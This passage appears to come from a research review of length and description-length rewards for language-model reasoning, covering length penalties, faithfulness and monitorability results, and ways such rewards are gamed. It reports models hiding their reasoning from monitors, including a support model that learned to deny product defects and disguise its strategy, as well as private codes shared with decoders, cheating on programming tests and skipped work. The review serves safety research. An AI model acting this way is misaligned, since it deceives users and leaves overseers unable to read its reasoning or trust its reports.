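log(odds of the short version after training) = log(odds before training) + λ × (tokens saved) / β.

The logarithms are natural. The runs with a tie used a β of 0.04. If the original model produces each version half the time and one is a token shorter, a λ of 0.01 should raise the shorter version's share to 56%, and a λ of 0.1 should raise it to 92%. Without the tie, the formula sets no limit on the shift, which continues as long as training does.

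Without the tie, the model chose the short version more than 98% of the time in both of the optional-"that" constructions it had trained on, even at the smallest length penalty. With the tie, the preference for short versions rose more gradually as λ increased.

Runs with neither a penalty nor a tie ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The model could therefore lose its mixture of long and short versions without any pressure on length, and the penalty determined which version remained.

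The habit spread to similar constructions that were not in the training data, such as "sure (that) the door was locked", but hardly to unrelated ones. For example, the model did not start replacing "in order to" with "to". Of four unrelated constructions, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the tie.

People use both versions, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which fits the hypothesis that speakers spread information evenly. A model that always omits "that" no longer makes this adjustment. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that the penalty makes text hard to read, since "knew the answer was wrong" is ordinary English that few readers would find difficult.

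Measuring length by surprisal would probably not have had the same effect, because the extra token adds no bits if the scoring model assigns both versions the same probability.

### What a model leaves out

Leaving out "that" removes a word, but a longer chain of thought gives a model whole steps to remove. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a reward that several later studies adopted:

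reward = C × (1 − α × S(z)).

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. z is how many standard deviations longer the attempt is than the average correct attempt at the same question. S is the logistic function, which turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.4, a correct attempt of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. Even the longest correct attempt gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

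They trained two models that already reasoned at length. The table shows the accuracy and average number of tokens for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | School problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH500) | Competition problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
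| α = 0 (no penalty) | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

Compared with training without a penalty, the strongest penalty cut tokens by 92% on school problems but only 16% on competition problems. Much of the removed text was padding. Asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page about apples, fingers, the number line, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic. After training, it used three sentences to identify the numbers, add them and state the sum. But accuracy on school problems fell by 11 percentage points, so the strongest penalty also removed work the model needed.

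Dividing each score by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, as DeepSeek's method described at the start does, can make α almost irrelevant. When every attempt at a question is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales these differences to a standard size, however small they were. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest attempt scores √3, about 1.73, whether α is 0.4 or 0.01. When Arora and Zanette included this step, the text shrank too quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. Trainers who use the standard procedure may therefore apply a much stronger penalty than they intended.

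Two researchers later trained other models with the same reward and looked for shortcuts outside mathematics. In one test, they gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling mistakes it contained. The original model was right 94% of the time because it went through the text word by word. After training at α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Telling the trained model to think step by step brought back the word-by-word check.

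In another test, a more heavily compressed version of the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return all the code. On two of the tasks, it often made the change and then stopped before copying out the rest, which needed no editing. Its performance fully recovered when the researchers rearranged the tasks so that a later part needed editing. The model seems to have done the important part of the job and skipped the tedious part. A language model that read its chain of thought found no sign that it would do this.

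The length penalty in these experiments applied to both the reasoning and the answer, which may explain why the model cut its answer short. A trainer who wants shorter explanations and complete answers should apply the penalty only to tokens in the explanation.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Some shortening can make a model more accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with several kinds of length penalty at different strengths. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On competition problems from 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per attempt, while the version without a penalty solved 19.5% with over 12,000. The pattern also appeared in programming. However, for Qwen3-1.7B, training without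 a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

To find out why long reasoning might do worse, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but individual attempts were more likely to differ from it. Suppose that at a medium length, a model's most common answer is right on 6 problems out of 10, and 90% of attempts give that answer. Those problems contribute 54 percentage points to its overall accuracy. If longer reasoning makes the most common answer right on 7 problems but only 70% of attempts give it, the contribution falls to 49 points. Longer reasoning would still be better for someone who samples many attempts and uses the most common answer.

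Timing matters too. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, found that a penalty applied from the first step of training could make a model's attempts collapse to very short texts before it had learned to solve the problems. Their solution, a "lazy" length penalty, has three conditions:

- It applies only to correct attempts.
- It ignores the first 200 or so tokens beyond the shortest correct attempt at the same question.
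- It switches off whenever accuracy falls more than about 5 percentage points below its best level so far.

If the shortest correct attempt takes 500 tokens and the longest takes 1,500, an attempt of 650 tokens earns a length bonus of 0.5, the same as the shortest. An attempt of 1,000 tokens earns 0, and the longest loses 0.5.

They started from Qwen2.5-7B and tested the method on logic puzzles about two to eight people. The table compares the method with other ways of controlling length.

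| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens during training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Penalty added in a separate stage after ordinary training | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| Penalty for exceeding a limit | 76% | 832 | 793 |
| Lazy penalty | 93% | 889 | 535 |

The lazy penalty gave the shortest final text and the highest accuracy. The gain was much smaller in mathematics, where the method reduced average length during training by 11% to 33% and left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Arora and Zanette's reward did badly on the puzzles, although at mild settings it had reduced accuracy only slightly in their own experiments. This is probably because Arora and Zanette started with models that could already reason at length, while Qwen2.5-7B still had to learn how to solve the puzzles.

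When Yuan and colleagues removed the 200-token allowance, the text became even shorter and accuracy fell. The allowance might also help readers, because the model could keep a reminder or a check without losing reward. But the reward does not encourage the model to use the spare tokens this way, and the researchers did not measure readability.

### Conflicting results on faithfulness

A shorter chain of thought might leave out the real reason for an answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should disclose this. Arora and Zanette reported that models disclosed the hint's influence less often after training with their length penalty. The two researchers who ran the spelling test reported that disclosure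 became more common, even with the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

The results differ mainly because the two pairs of researchers defined disclosure differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A chain that says "the professor thinks it is B, but I should work this out for myself" counts as disclosure only under the first definition. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same training can therefore seem to have opposite effects.

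| What the reasoning does with the hint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 20 | 40 |
| Mentions it, then claims to ignore it | 50 | 10 |
| Never mentions it | 30 | 50 |
| Faithful, if mentioning it is enough | 70% | 50% |
| Faithful, if it must appear as a reason | 20% | 40% |

The stricter test is closer to what faithfulness means, since a model that claims to ignore a hint and then follows it has given a false account. But a person overseeing the model might still find a mere mention of the hint useful as a warning. When the later researchers searched for keywords, they largely reproduced the original result. They also found that the numbers changed considerably depending on where the hint appeared in the prompt.

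Under the stricter test, disclosure rose roughly in line with how much training had shortened the model's reasoning on mathematics problems. Shorter chains were more faithful in the original model too, so disclosure might have risen only because training made short chains more common. To check this, the researchers took the original model's disclosure rate at each length and calculated what the overall rate would be if only the mix of lengths had changed. For the most strongly penalised version of Qwen3-4B, the change in lengths left 59% of the increase unexplained, and the researchers did not find what caused the rest.

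A broader comparison gives less encouraging results on a different measure. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models with a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other attempts. They measured faithfulness by *simulatability*, which is whether a reader given the explanation can predict what the model will do on new inputs. The readers were other language models. They saw the model's answer about one person, such as whether a patient had diabetes, and predicted its answer about a similar person, with and without the chain of thought. The score is

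(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

The original Olmo model's reasoning raised the readers' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible improvement. This score fell to about 22% after training with a target length and a budget of 512 tokens. Scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent, which limits how well any explanation can predict them. The original Olmo model diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in almost nobody else. With a target of 1,000 tokens, the trained version diagnosed diabetes in 91% of attempts for those patients, about half for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still gave glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but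 that explanation now predicted its answers much less well.

Shorter reasoning did not always lower the score. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for reasoning more briefly than in its other attempts shortened its reasoning by 65% and slightly raised its score, from 29.8% to 33.1%. Changes in the score were much more closely related to changes in consistency than to changes in length.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability by checking whether another model could detect from the reasoning that a cue had changed the answer. When the cue was a user's political views or other preferences, detection remained about as easy as before, even with chains up to 70% shorter. Many of the short chains still began by summarising the user's views.

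The results were worse for medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a statement that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. The smallest budget, 512 tokens, lowered the 0-to-1 monitorability score by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In some chains of thought, the model stopped mentioning the cue. In others, it claimed to have reached its conclusion on clinical grounds and mentioned the cue as agreeing with it. The size of the drop depended more on how far training had shortened the reasoning than on how many tokens remained.

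This last result is hard to reconcile with the increase in disclosure after training with Arora and Zanette's reward. Both tests measure whether the reasoning reveals a cue's influence, so differences in definition don't explain the conflict. The amount of shortening doesn't explain it either, since Arora and Zanette also made their models' reasoning much shorter. The type of penalty may matter. A model told to think for 512 tokens has to fit its reasoning within that limit, while a reward for shorter correct attempts lets a model use more tokens when a question needs them.

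Other studies also have mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, and one by Kaufmann and colleagues in which a length penalty reduced monitorability on simple tasks. Compressing GPT-OSS-120B, as described earlier, also lowered its monitorability score. The safest conclusion is that moderate shortening often leaves disclosure intact, but severe shortening risks reducing it. A trainer has to measure that risk for each model and penalty.

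### Strange writing without a length penalty

Models can also write unreadable reasoning when nobody is known to have trained them to be brief. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, though their final answers were coherent. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning became less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones trained in the same way.

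R1-Zero is the clearest evidence that brevity is not the only cause, because its chains of thought grew longer throughout training.

It is less clear whether the strange passages help the model. Cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests the model still needed what came afterwards. But stopping any chain of thought early would probably lower accuracy, and the removed text may have included ordinary reasoning as well as nonsense. The study considers several explanations for the strange passages, including hidden messages, leftover tokens that no longer do anything, and accidents of training.

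Researchers disagree about how typical such writing is. Some who have used DeepSeek's models extensively say that the models' reasoning is usually readable and that OpenAI's o3 is the exception. It wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Compression is a poor explanation for the repetition, because repeating a word does not save tokens. Others who studied o3 at different stages of training report that most of the repetition appeared during later safety training, but that some words had already taken on new meanings before then.

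A model's reasoning may also be readable because its developers trained it to be. Anthropic reportedly rewarded or penalised the reasoning text of earlier Claude models directly, and later models learned from examples of that text. The readable reasoning of these models therefore does not show how a model would reason if it were rewarded only for correct answers.

Changes in which words a model uses, or in what those words mean, are a separate problem from using fewer words. A token penalty does little to prevent these changes, but a penalty on surprisal under a frozen scoring model would discourage out-of-place words.

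## How the reward can be gamed

Measuring length by surprisal discourages out-of-place words, but a model can still earn a high reward without becoming easier to understand. This can happen without the model planning it, because training also reinforces text that scores well for the wrong reason.

### The decoder could already predict the answer

If the decoder gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 before reading anything, an empty explanation scores −0.07 bits, close to the maximum of 0. A 28-bit explanation that raised the probability to 0.99 would improve the prediction by only 0.06 bits, so it would outscore an empty one only if λ were below about 1/470. Researchers can detect this failure by checking whether the decoder predicts equally well without the explanation or with one written for another question.

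The usual remedy is to subtract the decoder's score without the explanation from its score with it. *RLP* (2025) does this while training a model on ordinary text. The model writes a thought before predicting the next token, and the reward is how much better it predicts that token than a baseline that writes no thought. The reward is zero if the thought doesn't help and negative if it makes the prediction worse.

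Subtracting the baseline shows which explanations are useless, but it doesn't affect training when all attempts at a question have the same target. The trainer then has to use the baseline in another way, such as by dropping questions that leave little to explain.

A stricter remedy is to hide the question from the decoder. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the answer from its chain of thought alone. The reward was the log-probability of the right answer after the model's chain, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigned to that answer after its own chain. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of a version that could still see the question.

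| Test | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

On arithmetic, the original model listed all the numbers and then stated a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time, which a reader can check. Damaging the chain also lowered the probability of the right answer more than it did in the version that could see the question, so the model depended more on the chain. But the chain has to repeat any facts from the question that the answer depends on, and a length penalty discourages this repetition.

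Even with a good baseline, the model can improve the decoder's prediction by just stating the answer. Suppose the answer has a probability of 1/1,024, so stating it takes about 10 bits and saves about 10 bits. This gains nothing at λ = 1, but it gains more than 9 bits at λ = 1/14, the sort of value that makes one-off reasoning worthwhile. No honest working could be much shorter than the answer itself.

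Anwar and colleagues checked whether answers copied into the chains of thought explained their gains in monitorability. Deleting the copies they could detect and having the monitors read the chains again made hardly any difference. But their reward didn't penalise length, so stating the answer alone had less of an advantage over showing the working than it would under a reward for short explanations. Copies are also harder to delete when the answer is a paragraph rather than a number. A stronger safeguard is to use one explanation for several related questions, because an answer to one doesn't help with the others.

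### The model and decoder share a private code

When a model and its decoder train together, they can come to use words differently from everyone else. The reward keeps rising because the decoder learns the new meanings. A trainer can detect this by giving the explanations to a decoder that took no part in the training. If the explanations reduce the answer from 10 bits to 1 for the trained decoder but only to 4 for the new one, a third of the trained decoder's reduction depends on something it shares with the model.

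Freezing the decoder prevents it from learning new meanings, but the model can still find wording that sways this particular decoder, even if a person would consider it irrelevant. Using several different decoders makes that less likely, since the wording has to work on all of them. The protection is incomplete because most language models are trained on similar text and may share the same quirks, including familiarity with jargon that the eventual reader doesn't know.

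Paraphrasing the explanation before the decoder reads it removes any meaning that depends on the exact words, but not meaning that depends on which topics the explanation mentions. The paraphrasing test on natural language autoencoders has the same weakness. A paraphrase can also damage precise content, such as a formula, or make a confusing explanation clearer than the model wrote it.

In Viteri and colleagues' method, one network both writes the chain and predicts the answer from it, so it could plausibly develop a private code. They penalised drift from the original model's wording, then tested the chains on other models. Chains that Llama 3.1 wrote for school mathematics problems also helped Mistral, Phi and GPT-2 predict the answers. They concluded that the reasoning was in ordinary language, since GPT-2 is too weak to decode anything sophisticated. This is good evidence against an elaborate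 code, but it doesn't show that the other models followed the reasoning, because a chain that ends by stating the answer would help GPT-2 too.

Another safeguard is Anwar and colleagues' limit on changing what a chain of thought leads to. When they removed it in their experiment on cheating at programming tests, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating instead of 37.4%, but it also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programs that did not cheat, instead of 3.9%.

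### The work moves out of the text

A model can also shorten its explanation by doing more of its reasoning in its activations, where a reader cannot see it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives reason to expect more of this. It studies two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how capable a model is when it writes no reasoning. The second is *controllability*, a model's ability to deliberately reshape its written reasoning, which might let it mislead a monitor.

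Base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they conclude that as models become more intelligent, their chains of thought will become harder to use for monitoring.

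*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity therefore means better compression. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the main stage of building a language model as training a compressor. A model seems to need to write down less as it gets better at compressing human text.

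draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. The post also points to looped networks, which pass their intermediate results through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

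The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend across the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. None of these results isolates the effect of rewarding brevity.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite seeming to contradict it, because a model can follow the steps it writes even if it could solve the problem without them.

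A short chain of thought is weak evidence that the model has written down all its reasoning. Suppose training cuts a chain from 700 tokens to 200 and accuracy stays the same. The missing 500 tokens may have been padding, or the model may now carry out those steps internally. The reward is the same in both cases. A trainer can check whether the model needs the remaining 200 tokens by making it answer without writing any reasoning. If it still gets the right answer, it did not need them, and they may have been written for the reader. If it fails, it was using the text for at least some of the work.

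Even that result does not guarantee that monitoring will work. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors still missed things in chains that the model had needed to reach its answer. Suppose a model ranks two job applicants by a weighted sum of their test scores. It needs to write out the arithmetic, but it chose the weights because of a remark in the prompt that favoured one applicant, and the chain never mentions the remark.

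A reward on the text cannot stop a model from working out the answer internally. Hiding the question from the decoder does not prevent this either, because the model still reads the question before it writes the chain. Viteri and colleagues argue that on hard problems the model cannot finish the calculation while reading, so it has to reason in the chain. That argument weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. It also becomes easier for a model to put just the answer in the chain, since it can do so only if it has already found the answer.

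### The explanation is short and false

A false explanation can be short and predict the target well if the target contains a consistent mistake. Suppose a hospital has always recorded one disease under the code for another. The shortest rule that predicts the records will include the mistake, and correcting it would lower the reward. The human simulator in the diamond example is similar, because it predicts what people believe instead of what is true.

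In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied how language models treat consistent and inconsistent errors. The training data contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in some runs, while in others all the errors for a given type of problem came from the same false rule.

The minimum description length principle suggests why this might matter. If each random error could take any of 12 forms, recording which one occurred takes log2 12, or 3.6 bits, per problem and about 18,000 bits for the whole set. A false rule has to be recorded only once, however many problems it covers. A learner that compresses its data should therefore favour the truth over random errors, but it would save few bits by favouring the truth over a consistent false rule.

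Krestnikov measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and all possible errors. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against the consistent false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either case. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the data instead of half, models preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

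The principle also predicts that the model should favour the truth more strongly over a false rule with more constants, because such a rule takes longer to state. This prediction failed when Krestnikov tested rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants. The correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. The result for one constant is also an exception to the main result, since the model preferred the truth even though the false rule was consistent.

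An earlier version of the work seemed to confirm a link with description length because it compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. If errors can take 12 forms, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model doesn't prefer the truth. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now calls compression "motivation, not a measured mechanism".

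The result depended on whether the model could predict the error. In one test, the model could learn to predict the error from a single digit in the problem, and the correct solution's share fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was unpredictable. Part of the fall may reflect general uncertainty, because the correct solution still received more probability than the particular error in the data.

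These experiments used small models that learned to continue text and were not rewarded for explanations, but they still support a practical distinction between random and consistent mistakes in the target. Random mistakes are hard to describe briefly, so they give a false explanation little advantage, while consistent mistakes can give it a substantial one. Testing on new cases from the same records will not expose consistent mistakes, because the new cases contain them too. The trainer needs a source that does not share the error, such as laboratory results for some of the hospital's patients. Such checks are expensive, and they are unavailable for questions that nobody can answer independently.

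### The model chooses easy data

So far, the trainer has chosen what the model must explain. If the model can choose, it can raise its reward by picking subjects that are easy to compress. For example, a thousand zeros in a row have a very short description, so describing them would earn a large reward for bits saved. Trainers can detect this problem when the reward rises but the model's score on a fixed set of subjects does not.

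Rewarding surprise has the opposite fault, because it makes random noise attractive. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *compression progress* is meant to avoid both. It rewards a learner for the number of bits by which learning shortens the description of the data it has already seen:

progress = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

The table applies this to invented data, each consisting of 1,000 symbols that are either 0 or 1.

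| Data | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern the learner has not yet found | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Once the learner has found a pattern, it has to find another to earn more reward. Forgetting the pattern and relearning it doesn't help if the reward also counts setbacks, because the loss cancels the gain. But a reward for progress depends on how much there was to learn, regardless of whether it was worth learning, so a telephone directory with some regularity in its numbers could earn more than a short law of physics.

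Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analysed which rewards of this general kind lead a learner to useful evidence. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the learner must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the machine's display off. Playing keeps the display on, and pressing buttons makes it show random digits and colours. The learner already knows the rule that generates them, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

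A learner loses no information by inspecting, because it can generate similar digits and colours itself. If it plays instead, it can never fully make up for skipping the inspection, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

Viteri and colleagues proved that several well-known rewards favour playing over inspecting. One is higher for observations the learner has rarely seen, and over 64 steps or more, every strategy that maximises it skips the inspection. The same is true of a reward for surprising observations, and of one for influencing what happens next, which the learner does by controlling the display.

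Rewarding changes in belief can also go wrong, because the total reward may depend on the path a belief takes as well as where it ends. A belief that moves from 50% to 80% and back has moved 60 points but ended where it started. Rewarding the total information gained about how the machine works is safer. If the number of possibilities is finite and the learner starts by giving each a nonzero probability, a strategy that gathers strictly better evidence always earns a higher reward.

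A simpler way to reward explanations is for the trainer to choose the cases and hide some of them from the model. The model then cannot pick easy subjects, but it explains only what the trainer thought to ask about.

### Whether to train on reasoning at all

Some researchers object to any reward that depends on a model's chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could read the chain of thought of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and detect when it cheated on programming tasks. Monitoring of this kind could be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. But training a model against such a monitor could teach it to keep cheating and hide its intent. *The Most Forbidden Technique* generalises this into a rule that developers should train on a model's outputs and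 never on the method they use to check for misbehaviour.

The strongest argument for the rule is that rewarding a chain of thought makes it less reliable as evidence. The chain can reveal misbehavior because the model wasn't rewarded for hiding it. Once the reward depends on the text, a chain that shows no misbehavior may mean that the model is behaving well or that training has removed the signs of misbehavior from the text, and a reader can't tell which.

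Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* applies this argument to a real case. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models. Redwood Research considers the model's reasoning significantly less trustworthy as a result. It suggests testing for such errors by changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes. A description-length reward would fail this test because it is designed to change with the chain of thought.

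The main reply is that some pressure on reasoning is unavoidable, so trainers should choose it deliberately. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so rewarding one can change the other. Redwood Research suspects that this effect, rather than the accidents, is the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists it among several ways reasoning can become harder to monitor and adds another, a reward that fails to capture what the trainer wanted. Companies also have a financial reason to shorten reasoning, whatever the effect on monitoring.

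A model can learn to hide its reasoning without any reward. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a customer-support model learned from a set of documents to deny product defects. The documents also described a threat to shut the model down and a monitor that read its reasoning. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, yet the model began to hide its strategy. It denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations, and a monitor recognised 39.5% of those denials as deceptive. After training with the mutual-information reward, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of conversations, and the monitor recognised 93.1% of those denials as deceptive.

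Leaving the reasoning unrewarded does not always protect it, and a suitable reward can repair some of the damage. The evidence is also a weaker argument against this reward than against penalties for suspicious thoughts, because this reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, and a chain of thought that openly plans a lie can score well. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the gains survive further training or a model that actively tries to evade monitoring.

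A full description-length reward is harder to defend, because it also penalises any text that does not help predict the target. If the target is the answer to a mathematics problem, the remark "this looks like a test" is penalised because it adds length without helping to predict the answer, even though it might be what a monitor needs to see. Much of the value of reading a chain of thought comes from finding things that nobody thought to include in a target.

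*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many organisations, recommends that developers consider how each decision affects monitorability, but it doesn't rule out every form of training pressure. A cautious design would leave the chain of thought unscored and reward only a separate explanation written afterwards. The reward could still change the chain of thought, because the same network writes both texts. Even unscored, the chain of thought might be hard to read. OpenAI's o3, which Redwood Research praises for openly describing its intent to misbehave, also gave some ordinary words new meanings in its reasoning.

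## Testing whether people can follow the result

Because a model can game a description-length reward, a trainer needs tests that aren't used in training. The easiest to run use another language model as the judge. The most informative measure what people can do with the explanation.

### Grades from another model

Emmons and colleagues wrote instructions for a language model to grade legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. A legibility of 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the question, and 4 means an unaided person can follow everything. Coverage ranges from 0 for none of the necessary steps to 4 for all of them. The table gives some of their examples, which are answers to a question about the longest side of a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4.

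| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and does the full calculation | 4 | 4 |
| Does the calculation without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the full reasoning in German, although the question is in English | 0 | 4 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the sums, seen while swimming in a lake | 2 | 2 |

Emmons and colleagues report the two grades separately. A trainer who wants a single number can use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the grades' product. It suits this purpose because clear writing can't make up for missing steps, and one low grade pulls the geometric mean down more than it does the ordinary average. Grades of 4 and 1 give 2 instead of 2.5, and the German example gets 0 instead of 2.

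Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. The scores include only difficult questions that the models answered correctly. To check the grader, the researchers deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility scores to half the maximum or less, and deleting steps lowered coverage scores. The grader can detect severe damage, but because all five models scored near the maximum, it may be too lenient to detect small differences between them.

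DeepSeek-R1's legibility score of 99.2% is also hard to reconcile with the study that often found nonsensical phrases in its reasoning. Grading only correct answers may explain part of the conflict, since R1's writing gets worse on harder questions.

A model grader may also miss problems that would stop a person. It can interpret specialist abbreviations and fill in a missing step without flagging the gap. Unlike the grader, a person may be tired after 5,000 tokens and have forgotten what a symbol introduced on the first page meant. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability affects which steps a chain can leave out and still get full marks. They also advise against training on the grades, because a model could learn to satisfy the grader without becoming easier to monitor.

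### Predicting what the model will do

Readers can find a text clear and still misunderstand how the model works. Simulatability tests check for this by having readers predict the model's answers. In *ConSim* (2025), the reader learns what the task is, studies examples of the model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicts its answers to new questions. The score is the share of correct predictions.

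*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses a variant that suits written reasoning better. The reader sees one question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a different version of the question. Suppose a model recommends a courier for a 3 kg parcel. If its explanation is that couriers are cheaper for parcels over 2 kg, a reader can predict its advice for a parcel of 1.5 kg or 5 kg. If its explanation is only that a courier is best for this parcel, the reader has to guess, and may say so in the test. A good explanation has *generality*, which means readers can infer the model's answers to other questions from it, and *precision*, which means those inferences match the model's actual answers.

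A reader can also predict well without learning anything from the explanation. The question alone may be enough to predict the answer, or the explanation may state the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes both problems, which also affect the reward. Subtracting the reader's accuracy without the explanation corrects for the first. *ALMANACS* (2023) avoids the second by showing explanations only with the example questions, not with the questions whose answers the reader has to predict.

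*ALMANACS* calls human readers the gold standard for these tests but uses GPT-4 instead, because people are slow and expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined whether such substitutes use the explanations. They had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's professions from their biographies. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the language models scored above 70% on several data sets. To do so, they must have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the cases it got wrong, without seeing any of its answers.

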